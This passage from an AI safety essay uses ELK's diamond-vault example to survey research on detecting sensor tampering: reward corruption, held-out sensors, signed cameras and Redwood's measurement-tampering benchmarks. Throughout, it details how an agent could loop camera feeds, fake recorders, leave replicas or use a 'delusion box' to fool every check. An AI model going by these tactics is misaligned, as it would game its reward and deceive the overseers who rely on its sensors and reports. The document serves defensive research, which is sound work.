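The worn bolt and the plain loop have the same total but different parts, so Byrnes's proposal does recover information that a single value loses. But the agent picks the plan with the highest total, which is the one in the last row, where both parts look healthy. If every signal that the owner can inspect is also part of the reward, the agent tends to reject the plans with a visible conflict anyway.

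His other reason concerns what happens when people change the reward. An ordinary critic has to relearn its forecasts, which can take a long time. With separate values, an owner who finds out that the camera is unreliable can drop the camera part from the sum at once. Bolting the door is then worth 4.75 and a plain loop is worth 0. The policy might still suggest the loop out of habit, but the agent would turn it down when comparing values. (Faking the weight is still worth 4.9, so the owner would not be safe.)

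Byrnes presents the idea as a marginal improvement to interpretability and control, and has kept it in his later work. *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, a forum post about that work, compares his picture of a brain-like AI to a model-based actor-critic agent with a multi-dimensional value function.

### A signal for the diamond itself

The owner wants a cumulant that is 1 in every hour when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise. The definition of a GVF allows this, because White writes the cumulant as a function of the state of the world, including parts that the agent cannot observe. With this cumulant, the GVF is w, the expected intended return from the earlier argument.

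Learning is where it goes wrong, because the update needs an actual number every hour. White says that in practice the number comes from information available to the agent. This creates a dilemma for the owner:

- If some device or person can record whether the diamond is there, the record is one more reading, and a capable enough agent can fake it.
- If nothing can record it, there is no number to put into the update, and the forecast has no training target.

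Labelling an output "diamond present" makes no difference, since the network learns to forecast whatever numbers the owner supplies under that name. (An agent with an explicit model of the world might compute a value from its beliefs about the diamond, without learning it from a recorded signal, but that is a different approach.)

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because some records are much harder to fake than others, and a record only has to be correct while the forecast is learning from it. If the owner could get correct records during training, the forecast might still work afterwards, when nobody can check. The owner could try to get a "diamond present" signal by taking it from a simulator, asking people for labels, or forecasting what an inspector would find.

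### Taking the true state from a simulator

In a simulator, a program can read the diamond's true position from memory. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, used such information to train a robot arm to pick up, push and move a block. The critic received the simulator's full state, including the block's position. The actor, which chooses actions, received only camera images with depth information. The reward depended on the block's true distance from its target.

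The finished actor, which had not trained on any real-world data, then controlled a real arm and succeeded in all five attempts at each of the three tasks. An otherwise similar agent whose critic also learned from images failed every time. So a critic with access to the true state can be very useful in training.

The critic can't flag tampering in the vault because it takes the true state as its input, and an owner who knew where the diamond was would not need a forecast. Pinto and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the actor after training.

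The owner would need a different forecaster, one that takes pictures and commands as inputs and learns from the simulator's record of the diamond. Pinto and colleagues did something close to this in a further experiment, where they trained one layer of the actor to predict the full state from the images. This made training faster and more stable. In the vault, such a forecaster would have a training target of 0 for every simulated loop, and it could learn to output 0 because its inputs would include the commands to the cable.

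But the experiments provide little evidence about cameras that hide the true state. As *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out, each image in Pinto and colleagues' work gave a virtually complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. The images were just a more complicated form of the state. A looped feed contains no information about the present state, so any such information would have to come from the other inputs.

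The forecaster also has to work outside the simulator. Pinto and colleagues randomly varied the textures, lighting and camera position during training. Without that variation, their agent performed perfectly in simulation but failed all fifteen attempts on the real arm. The variation helped because a block in a new light is still where the camera shows it. After tampering, the picture may no longer match the object, and programmers would have to simulate many kinds of tampering to prepare a forecaster for that. If their simulator has no camera cable, the agent can't loop the feed in training, and the forecaster never learns what happens to the diamond when the feed is looped.

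### Asking people for labels

People could supply the "diamond present" signal for the real vault. If they judge this from the video, the loop fools them as before, and the forecast for the loop is again 9.9.

People give better labels when they open the vault. Suppose the owner audits one night in ten, chosen at random, and relies on video labels for the rest. If the forecaster trains on all the labels together, and nothing in its inputs shows which nights the owner will audit, it learns the average of the audit and video labels. Its forecast for the loop is 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.91, which sets off no alarm. The owner should therefore discard the video labels and train only on the audited nights. The forecast for the loop is then correctly 0, but the forecaster has a tenth as much data. Unless the owner staged the loop, each audited example of a successful one also comes from a night when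 she lost a diamond.

### Forecasting what an inspector would find

An audit covers only the nights when somebody looks. For the other nights, the owner can use a general value function (GVF) to forecast what an inspector would report if she went in.

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, thinks that all knowledge works this way. On his account, knowing that your keys are in your pocket means predicting that you would feel them if you put your hand in. The prediction is about what could happen, so it can be right even if you never reach for the keys.

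For the vault, the policy is to send an inspector now. The cumulant is 0 until she reports, then 1 if she reports a diamond and 0 if she doesn't. The horizon γ is 1 until the report arrives and 0 afterwards. The forecast is then the probability that she would report a diamond. The critic's forecast doesn't contain this information when the agent doesn't plan to send anyone.

Suppose each plan has already succeeded or failed by the time the inspector arrives. As before, one glass copy fools her with probability 0.6 and a better copy with probability 0.99.

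| Plan | Critic's forecast | Chance that she would report a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Loop the feed | 9.9 | 0 |
| Loop the feed and leave a poor copy | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| Loop the feed and leave a good copy | 9.9 | 0.99 |

An alarm that rings below 0.9 catches the plain loop and the poor copy. It also rings for a bolt that holds only 60 per cent of the time, which the owner would want to know about. It misses the good copy, and it would also miss the case that most worries Christiano and colleagues, in which the AI writes the inspector's report itself. The four-step argument still applies, but the owner now has a reading that is harder to fake than a picture.

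This inspector rarely has to visit and doesn't set the reward, unlike the hourly inspector considered earlier. The owner can consult the forecast every hour with very little computation. The visits supply the training data, so some must take place while the agent is tampering. Suppose the owner sends the inspector in a random 1 per cent of hours, and that loops are running in 1 per cent of hours. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the inspector makes about 88 visits, and about one of them coincides with a loop. A neural network is unlikely to learn much from one example.

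If the owner sends the inspector only when something looks wrong, the data could be even worse, because a good loop looks normal. The forecaster would then have to generalise from nights without loops, when the picture always matched the inspector's report, and it might learn to predict whatever the picture shows. The value of reconnecting the camera is hard to forecast for the same reason, since the agent hardly ever takes that action. With inspections, though, the owner can fix the problem by paying for more visits, or by staging loops and sending the inspector in to see the result.

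The forecast can also miss a theft that happens after the inspection. Suppose the agent has just looped the feed, and the thief needs two hours to take the diamond but the inspector needs only one to check on it. She will find the diamond in its place, so the forecast is close to 1 even though the diamond is about to disappear. The owner can add a second forecast for a policy in which the agent carries on as usual for a day before the inspector goes in. This requires no extra visits, because each random visit also provides the outcome for a second forecast made a day earlier.

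The owner also has to decide what the policy has the agent do during the visit. If the agent keeps control of the actuators, it might put a copy of the diamond on the pedestal when the inspector arrives, and an accurate forecast would account for that. The policy could instead switch the actuators off until she has reported, which leaves only deceptions the agent prepared in advance. Even so, the visit can change what it is meant to measure. A thief who hears the inspector coming may run away without the diamond, so the forecast would be high even though he would have taken it if there had been no visit.

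### Whether an accurate forecast counts as knowledge

Suppose a system's inspection forecast has been right on every visit so far. Researchers who work on GVFs disagree about whether this would justify saying that the system knows if the diamond is in the vault.

Sutton and colleagues judge a forecast's accuracy by how closely it matches the value function it approximates, and they hope to extend this standard to all knowledge of the world. Ring goes further and says that statements about an objective world have meaning only to the extent that they reduce to predictions about someone's own senses and actions.

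I don't think Ring's view makes a perfect copy as good as the diamond, because the possible tests go far beyond the sensors in the vault. Somebody could scratch the glass, or search the thief's house. But a forecaster learns only from the tests that somebody has carried out, and the owner may not have thought of the one that would tell the copy from the diamond.

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, argue that accuracy is not enough to make a prediction knowledge. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a traveller driving through countryside full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the only real barn. The traveller correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. A forecast that relies on the camera picture is similarly right by luck on a night when nobody has tampered with the camera. Kearney and Pilarski also point out that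 measured accuracy always depends on which situations are tested, and that no set of situations is objectively the right one. As with the critic, accuracy on quiet nights is little evidence of accuracy when the camera is showing a loop.

The forecast with the lower error can even be the worse one. Kearney and Pilarski compared two forecasts of a robot arm's elbow angle over about the next two and a half seconds. One rose and fell before the angle did. The other followed the current angle, yet had the lower error.

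The same thing can happen with the weight forecast. A record of 1,000 hours might end with a theft through an unbolted door. If the correct forecast is 10 until the thief arrives, a forecaster that outputs 10 whenever the plate reads the diamond's weight is wrong only in the last two hours, by 8.1 and then by 9, so its average error is about 0.017. A second forecaster detects the thief at once and gives the correct forecast for both of those hours, but outputs 9.9 in every earlier hour. Only the second would have warned the owner, but its average error is about 0.1, nearly six times as large.

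Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, found that such mistakes spread when one forecast builds on another. Their agent moved around a square pen in Minecraft and forecast whether it could touch a wall by reaching out. One version of the forecast used pixels from the agent's view. The other used a single input that never changed, so it could only follow the current sense of touch, yet it did better on a standard measure of learning error. The researchers then used each version as the cumulant for forecasts about what the agent could touch after turning left or right. With the constant-input version, the agent forecast a wall on its left even as it turned away from the wall.

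Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, argue that a GVF blurs all of an agent's experience together, so an agent with only GVFs could not tell that the wall it just bumped into is the one it hit a hundred steps ago. The owner cares about one particular diamond, and a forecast that an inspector would report "a diamond" does not show that the diamond is hers. Kearney and Oxton suggest that a model relating many forecasts might supply the missing concept of an object.

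Kearney and colleagues' remedy is to examine how a forecast works as well as how often it is right. In Minecraft, they let the learning algorithm adjust a separate step size for each input feature, then combined the step sizes with the learned weights to measure each feature's relevance. This measure distinguished the useful touch forecast from the one that only followed the current reading. An owner could try something similar with the inspection forecast. If it depended heavily on the camera picture and hardly at all on the door or the commands to the cable, she would have good reason to distrust it, however accurate it had been. But the Minecraft forecasts were weighted sums of features the researchers had chosen, and it is much harder to tell which inputs a forecast relies on in a deep network.

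## Adding more sensors and holding some back

An owner who can't tell which readings a forecast relies on can still put more sensors in the vault. More sensors often make tampering harder, so the agent will tamper less. But the critic's forecast may stay high when the agent does tamper.

### Five sensors in the reward

Suppose the owner adds a second camera, an infrared camera, a pressure plate and a laser beam that the diamond blocks. The agent now receives its reward of 1 only in hours when all five readings show the diamond. For each new sensor, it has a trick that works with probability 0.9, and the loop still fools the first camera with probability 0.99. As before, each trick either works permanently or fails immediately.

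If each sensor has its own channel to the owner and the tricks succeed or fail independently, all five tricks work with probability 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.65. Tampering is then worth about 6.5. Bolting the door is still worth 9.5, because all five sensors show the diamond when it is really there, so an accurate critic now gives bolting the higher value.

If all five sensors send their readings through one recorder, the agent can fake the recorder's output without touching the sensors. If that works with probability 0.99, tampering is worth 9.9 again, so the four extra sensors have not reduced its value.

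| Arrangement | Chance that tampering earns the reward | Value of tampering | Value of bolting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Five sensors on separate channels, all must show the diamond | 0.65 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Five sensors on one recorder, all must show the diamond | 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Five sensors on separate channels, any three are enough | 0.996 | 9.96 | 9.5 |

With separate channels, one extra sensor would have been enough to change the agent's choice, since it lowers the value of tampering to 8.9. But this depends on how reliable the tricks are. If each of the five works with probability 0.99, tampering is worth 9.51 and the agent chooses it again.

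Three more sensors would lower the value for tampering to 4.7 and trigger an alarm set at 5. A worn bolt that holds 47 per cent of the time would trigger it too, so, as with the inspector's visits, the lower value does not make the forecast easier to interpret.

The owner might want to relax the rule, as in the last row of the table, because real sensors sometimes misread. If each of the four new sensors misreads one hour in ten, the value of bolting falls to about 6.2. Fake readings have no such errors, so tampering is still worth 6.5 and becomes the better plan. If she instead gives the reward whenever any three sensors show the diamond, most misreadings no longer block it, but neither do failed tricks. Tampering is then worth slightly more than it was with one camera.

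Majority votes have the same weakness in computer security. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) considers several detectors that classify network traffic when an attacker may have corrupted some of them. It has all the corrupted detectors give the same wrong answer, because that is the hardest case for a vote. The system that weighs the detectors' answers can also pass the case to a human analyst instead of deciding.

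The vault's owner could likewise treat any disagreement between sensors as a reason to check the vault. With separate channels, about 35 per cent of attempts to fool all five sensors would leave some readings good and others bad, so she would catch those attempts from the readings alone. With a shared recorder, the readings all change together and she would see no disagreement.

### Searching for a plan that fools everything

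The 0.65 figure applies to one set of tricks, and an agent that considers many plans can look for better ones. Suppose one plan in a million fools every sensor with probability 0.99. A person inventing plans by hand would probably never think of one, but a search through a billion plans would cover about a thousand, each with a forecast value of 9.9. If the best honest plan has a forecast value of 9.5, a search that takes the highest forecast will pick one of the plans that fool the sensors.

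Adding sensors reduces the number of tampering plans that work. If each sensor defeats nine in ten of the remaining plans, three more leave about one plan in a billion. An agent that searches a billion plans still has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and it can offset each further sensor by searching ten times as many plans. Even this estimate assumes that every new sensor is a separate obstacle, which is false for a plan that takes over a recorder the sensors share.

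### Why ARC does not want to rely on sensors

Christiano and colleagues consider having many cameras watch each other, so that it is hard to tamper with all of them at once. They think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but are not satisfied with that because a sufficiently sophisticated system might get past them all, and people would only learn by experience whether it could. They also think it dangerous and unstable for an owner to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from her own AI. They would prefer not to have powerful systems searching for ways to fool people in the first place.

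They are mostly concerned with systems more capable than today's. They fear that a safety method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also suspect that the worst case may be easier to research, because they can test a proposal against simple imagined examples without waiting for experiments.

Someone guarding a vault today could reply that making tampering difficult may be enough. Real agents search a limited number of plans, and many learn only from what they try. Suppose an agent exploring at random tries each of the five tricks independently, one time in a hundred. It tries all five together only one time in ten billion, and it gets no reward if only four succeed, so it may never learn the combination.

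The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals. Some of them added sensors, randomised them or made them harder to tamper with. ARC replied that it is generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent the tampering.

I think the practical reply is right for many present systems, but the owner may not notice when it stops being right. When the agent first finds a plan that fools every sensor, all five readings stay good and the critic's forecast rises from 9.5 to 9.9.

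### What a signature protects

The owner can also make the sensors harder to fake. A camera can sign each picture by computing a code from the picture and the time with a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can check the code. If the agent alters the picture later, the code no longer matches. If it replays yesterday's footage, the time is wrong. A tamper-evident case protects the key, for instance by erasing it when somebody opens the camera.

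Signatures would stop both the looped feed and the faked recorder, but they protect only the path from the camera to the owner. If the agent holds a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the camera takes a genuine picture of the photograph and signs it.

| Attack | Does a signed camera expose it? |
|---|---|
| Replaying old footage | Yes, the signed time is wrong |
| Faking the recorder's output | Yes, the agent has no key to sign with |
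| Holding a photograph in front of the lens | No |
| Leaving a glass copy on the pedestal | No |
| Stealing the camera's key | No |

Attaching electronics to the diamond doesn't rule out tampering. Suppose a chip on the diamond sends a signed signal every second to show that the diamond is still in the vault. A thief can pull the chip off and leave it behind. If removing the chip breaks it, he can cut the diamond and leave the piece with the chip attached. The owner could cover every side with fragile chips, but that only guards against attacks somebody has already thought of. She can't assume there are no others without assuming the problem is already solved.

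*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* makes a similar distinction. Its attacks change only the detectors' output. It excludes attacks that alter the network traffic itself, because those would also change the raw data that its independent check reads.

A signature can still make the vault safer. If the photograph fools the camera with probability 0.9, tampering is worth 9 and the agent does better by bolting the door. Five signed sensors make the vault safer still if the agent has to fake the diamond's look, temperature and weight separately. But a replica that matches all three fakes them at once, so the scene can be a shared weak point, as the recorder was.

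### When cross-checks recover the true reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out when an agent can learn the true reward even though some of its observations are false. In their model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The function changes nothing while the camera works, but turns a 0 into a 1 once the feed is looping.

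"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no agent can cope with arbitrary corruption of its reward. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

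In one of their examples, a robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but the baking reward could be the false one. In the vault, the agent observes a reward of 1 whether it bolts the door or loops the feed. Without further assumptions, it cannot tell which reward to distrust.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the designers have made certain states safe, so that observations there are correct, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail badly, because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so all its evidence about the looped feed comes from times when the feed was looping. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly.

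The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning (Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval, described earlier, also separates acting from evaluation). They prove that a suitable agent's average regret falls to zero if at least one of these conditions holds for every state:

- the agent can observe that state's reward from a safe state;
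- the agent can observe that state's reward from more than 2q states.

A safe state gives the right answer by definition. At most q states are corrupt, so a majority vote among more than 2q states also gives the right answer. If q is 2, for example, five states are enough, because three correct observations outnumber two false ones. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, an assumption that fails if a thief takes the diamond for good.

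Having five sensors does not by itself meet the second condition, because the theorem counts the states from which the agent observes, and a single corrupt state can falsify every reading the agent receives there. Even if we apply the voting argument to sensors directly, it requires that the agent can fool at most two of the five, and the tricks in the numerical example fool between four and five on average.

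An evaluation from somewhere the tampering does not reach is more promising. Everitt and colleagues suggest occasionally giving the agent a careful human evaluation when it is back in the lab. The robot could also ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worth anything. Stories are another source, since the agent can hear a story about a theft wherever it is. Watching a person's actions is a borderline case, because they mostly reveal the value of states she could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues think combining several sources is often safest.

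If the owner got the correct reward this way and trained the critic on it, the forecast for a loop would fall towards 0 and the alarm would ring. The cross-checks would have fixed the forecast by fixing the reward. But this works only if the person in the lab knows what happened in the vault. She could easily say that a looped feed deserves no reward, but still misjudge a string of commands that she doesn't recognise as a loop.

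Where cross-checks are impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the options with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. Suppose the billion plans above include a million good ways of bolting the door and the thousand that fool every sensor. A search for the highest forecast picks tampering, but a random choice from these two groups combined picks it about one time in a thousand. The benefit shrinks if good honest plans are rarer, and with only a thousand of them the random choice would pick tampering half the time.

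The experiment used a small gridworld with several goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, choosing among tiles with observed reward of at least 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent earned far more true reward, although the amount varied a lot between runs. Both agents had nearly the same observed reward, so a person watching only that number could not have told which one was stuck on the corrupt tile.

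### Holding sensors out of the reward

The owner can leave some sensors out of the reward, as she did with the pressure plate in the earlier weight forecast, so that the agent has no reason to fool them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses this and several related ideas from John Maxwell and others.

In the simplest version, the owner puts a second sensor on a closed circuit that is missing from the AI's model of the vault. The AI chooses its plan using the first sensor, and the owner checks the second in secret. With four extra sensors, she has to decide how many to hold back.

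| Where the four extra sensors go | Value of tampering with the reward's sensors | Agent's choice if the bolt works | What held-out sensors show if the agent tampers only with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the reward | 6.5 | Bolt | There are none |
| All held out | 9.9 | Loop | Four empty readings |
| One in the reward, three held out | 8.9 | Bolt | Three empty readings |

Putting every sensor in the reward discourages tampering most but leaves no independent check. Holding them all out gives the owner a good check, but the agent loops the feed and she loses a diamond. Putting some in the reward and holding out the rest does better in this example. The agent prefers a working bolt to tampering. If the bolt breaks and the agent tampers, three sensors reveal the theft, but the critic's forecast of 8.9 still does not.

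The agent may still fool a held-out sensor by accident, for example by putting a screen in front of two cameras when only one of them affects its reward.

Adding sensors to the reward can make such accidents more likely. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 only if all ten cameras show the desired result, and it can fool each camera separately with probability 0.9. Fooling them one by one has an expected reward of about 3.5. A glass copy that fools all ten together with probability 0.9 has an expected reward of 9, so the agent prefers the copy. The copy would also fool a held-out camera. The owner should therefore hold back a different kind of sensor that takes separate work to fool.

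An outside thief wants to fool the owner and not just raise the reward, so he will fake every sensor he knows about. The owner may still be able to catch him by comparing new pictures with old ones. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief hasn't noticed, his fake picture will lack it. This check fails if he loops real footage, because the footage includes the flaw.

If the sensor readings are faked perfectly, they are the same whether or not the diamond is there, so a predictor can forecast them without working out where it is. *Is ELK enough?* explores plans in which every sensor receives the data it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. For some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would then answer that the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it was.

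Held-out sensors also become less informative each time the owner acts on them. Suppose she thinks honest guards are equally likely to be easy or hard to train. The table shows what share of new designs would be of each type in each case.

| Type of design | If honest guards are easy to train | If honest guards are hard to train |
|---|---|---|
| Guards the diamond | 90% | 1% |
| Fools only the reward's sensors | 9% | 98% |
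| Fools every sensor | 1% | 1% |

If the first design she tries passes the held-out check, it is honest with probability 0.98. With the same sensor, that probability falls to 0.89 if the first pass comes after one failure, to 0.64 after two, and toward 0.5 after many. It falls because each failure is evidence that she is in the hard case, where an honest design is as rare as one that fools every sensor. If she also adjusts each new design to avoid whatever the sensor caught, a pass is even weaker evidence of honesty.

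A held-out sensor also effectively becomes part of the reward if she switches the agent off whenever that sensor shows an empty pedestal. Switching the agent off ends its reward, so it can learn to avoid this by fooling the sensor.

ARC's own counterexample applies to reporters. Suppose people consult the held-out sensors before labelling the reporter's training data. The human simulator can then predict all the sensors, including the held-out ones, and answer as a person who had seen every reading would. This may take little extra computation. The AI might notice the held-out sensors, or work out from the owner's past behaviour where she tends to put them. Even if it isn't sure a sensor exists, it can still predict what the sensor would show.

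### Sensors that nobody has installed

A real sensor covers one spot, and the owner can afford only a limited number. Another proposal is to train a model to forecast any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. For a camera, the description could be six numbers, three for its position and three for the direction it points. During training, the owner repeatedly places a camera at random and records its picture. Afterwards, she can use the model to forecast the picture from a place with no camera.

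This could allow a thorough check with very few resources. Suppose a trick fools cameras in nine positions out of ten. One real camera placed at random would miss it 90 per cent of the time, but cameras at 50 random positions would all miss it only about half a per cent of the time. A model could also search for a sensor whose predicted reading would change a person's verdict from "safe" to "stolen".

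ARC describes two ways this could fail. The first arises because every description in the training data belonged to an installed camera. A model that knows which cameras exist might take a made-up description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. It would then predict what such odd data would contain, which could be very different from the view from the spot described.

In ARC's other case, no sensor would help. The AI has built tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes and respond to every test. If somebody broke a fake egg, the machines would make the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk. In ARC's more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. It would have found the imaginary camera too, so the correct forecast for that camera is a faked picture.

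Describing sensors in words would extend the idea to sensors that nobody knows how to build, such as a "diamond presence sensor". A model would be even more likely to have learned that such a sensor doesn't exist. The name also provides no correct readings to learn from, as with a cumulant labelled "diamond present".

### New experiments and visible tampering

The owner could also wait until the agent has acted and then ask another AI to design an experiment. That AI might guide her through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. This goes further than forecasting an inspector's report, since the AI can propose a test she would not have thought of.

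ARC objects that the tampering may affect the equipment that records the experiment's result, or the actuators that carry it out. An experiment can also create the evidence it was meant to find. If the second AI can tamper with an accurate camera to make its picture look suspicious, a suspicious picture no longer shows that the first AI did anything wrong.

One response is to count the steps needed to produce the suspicious picture, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it from scratch. In ARC's example of how this can fail, tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. If the AI spends 200 steps tampering, undoing the work takes only 10, which reveals the tampering. If it spends 3,100 steps, undoing the work takes 300, more than the 200 needed to tamper from scratch, so the more thoroughly tampered room looks more innocent.

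Another proposal is to look for visible tampering that resembles hidden tampering. To loop the feed, the agent must specify which footage to play. If a small change to its commands would put a cartoon on the screen, people could tell that the original commands controlled the picture, even if they didn't understand how.

But some plans may fail completely after any small change. ARC imagines an AI that first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code computed in advance. Changing any of those actions triggers the device, so no cartoon appears. A less contrived example is a plan in which each action depends on delicate effects of the earlier ones.

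ARC says these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. It also says the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether having several measurements helps to detect tampering. They define measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, classes this as a type of reward hacking.

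They built four datasets of text. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault after this code runs? | Shine, hardness and printed description |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | Bank website, phone call to the bank and transaction records |
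| Text properties | Does the text meet the last condition on a list? | Three questions about an edited version of the text |
| Function correctness | Is this program correct? | Results of test cases |

The first dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each carry out a few actions. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that measures the vault's shine and the code that prints its contents. All three measurements falsely indicate that the diamond is there, each because of a different change.

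Every dataset has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. The trusted set represents the simple cases that people understand. In the untrusted set, an example whose measurements are all good may be a "real positive" or a "fake positive", and the detector gets no labels that distinguish the two. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

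Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of turning those models into detectors without using the true answers:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to distinguish untrusted examples whose measurements conflict from trusted examples. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model to failed tampering.
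- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements, in the hope that the fakes look stranger than the real positives.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the direction in the model's activations that records whether all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on the trusted set. The probe has to find some other difference, which might be the truth.
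- **Exclusion fine-tuning** leaves out some untrusted examples when training the model to predict whether all the measurements are good. This is meant to stop that prediction from relying on signs of tampering.

A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, a ranking measure like the one in Johnston and colleagues' tests. The detectors were compared with a probe trained on the true answers and with simple baselines, such as training the model only on the trusted set. The middle column below gives a similar score for predicting individual measurements.

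| Dataset | Predicting a measurement | Detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | The three probing techniques beat the baselines, with evidence of tampering best |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No technique beat the baselines |

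On the vault, the paper reports in its results section that none of the four techniques came close to the probe trained on the true answers, but in its summary table that they did. On the stories, that probe was nearly perfect and no other technique came near it. Some detectors trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes above the real positives.

Roger and colleagues suspect that failed tampering explains part of the pattern. In the vault and the stories, conflicting measurements are strong evidence of tampering. In the other two datasets, measurements can conflict without tampering. For example, code with an honest mistake might fail one test and pass another.

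In the five-sensor example with separate channels, about 35 per cent of tampering attempts leave conflicting readings for a probe to learn from. With one shared recorder, the fake readings either all appear or all fail to appear, so the probe has no conflicts to learn from. Separate channels therefore help the detector as well as making tampering harder.

These methods also need a model that predicts several measurements, or one rich measurement such as a video. Roger and colleagues say that a single yes-or-no measurement is not enough, so a critic that forecasts only the total reward would not work. They suggest turning the agent's policy network into a measurement predictor. In the vault, the owner could give that network outputs that forecast each sensor's reading, then look for tampering in the layers those outputs share.

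The datasets were fixed, so no agent was trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues point out that an agent in training has an incentive to avoid conflicting measurements, which would leave a detector with fewer examples. They suggest that people could stage partial tampering, since fooling one sensor is easier than fooling all of them. Researchers could also train a version of the agent with a weaker penalty for conflicts and collect its failed tampering attempts in a safe setting.

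*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* relates the problem to OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hoping that it learns to do better than the labels. In the vault, the sensor readings serve as the weak labels. The team thinks that detecting tampering is more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalisation in general, though solving the general problem would be more valuable.

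No later work seems to report better scores on the four datasets. Johnston and colleagues' detectors, described earlier, addressed a related problem in 2025, but with different tasks and models that had no sensors to tamper with. Roger and colleagues had asked for tests with reinforcement-learning agents that are rewarded for avoiding detection. In Uesato and colleagues' earlier experiment with the blocks, the agent learned to tamper without triggering a detector that had previously caught every case, so detectors might fail these tests too.

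## Computing value from what the agent believes about the world

All the forecasts so far are trained on numbers that a person or a device records, and an agent that can fake the record can keep the forecast high. An agent with an explicit model of the world can instead use that model to compute the probability that the diamond is in the vault, and treat that probability as the reward for the hour, so nobody has to record anything. The first step of the argument against value forecasts, that training fits the critic to measured reward, then no longer holds.

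The idea came out of theoretical work on agents that can choose what they see.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that controls how the box changes the observations. The looped camera feed is a crude delusion box that can change observations in only one way.

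Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that plan perfectly and differ in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence that counts |
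| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

They calculate how sure the reinforcement-learning agent has to be that the box exists before it uses it. Let P be that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward for honest work, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always paid the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). A guard whose bolt earns 0.95 an hour on average will use the box by the time it is about 95 per cent sure. If honest work earns only 0.5, about 67 per cent is enough.

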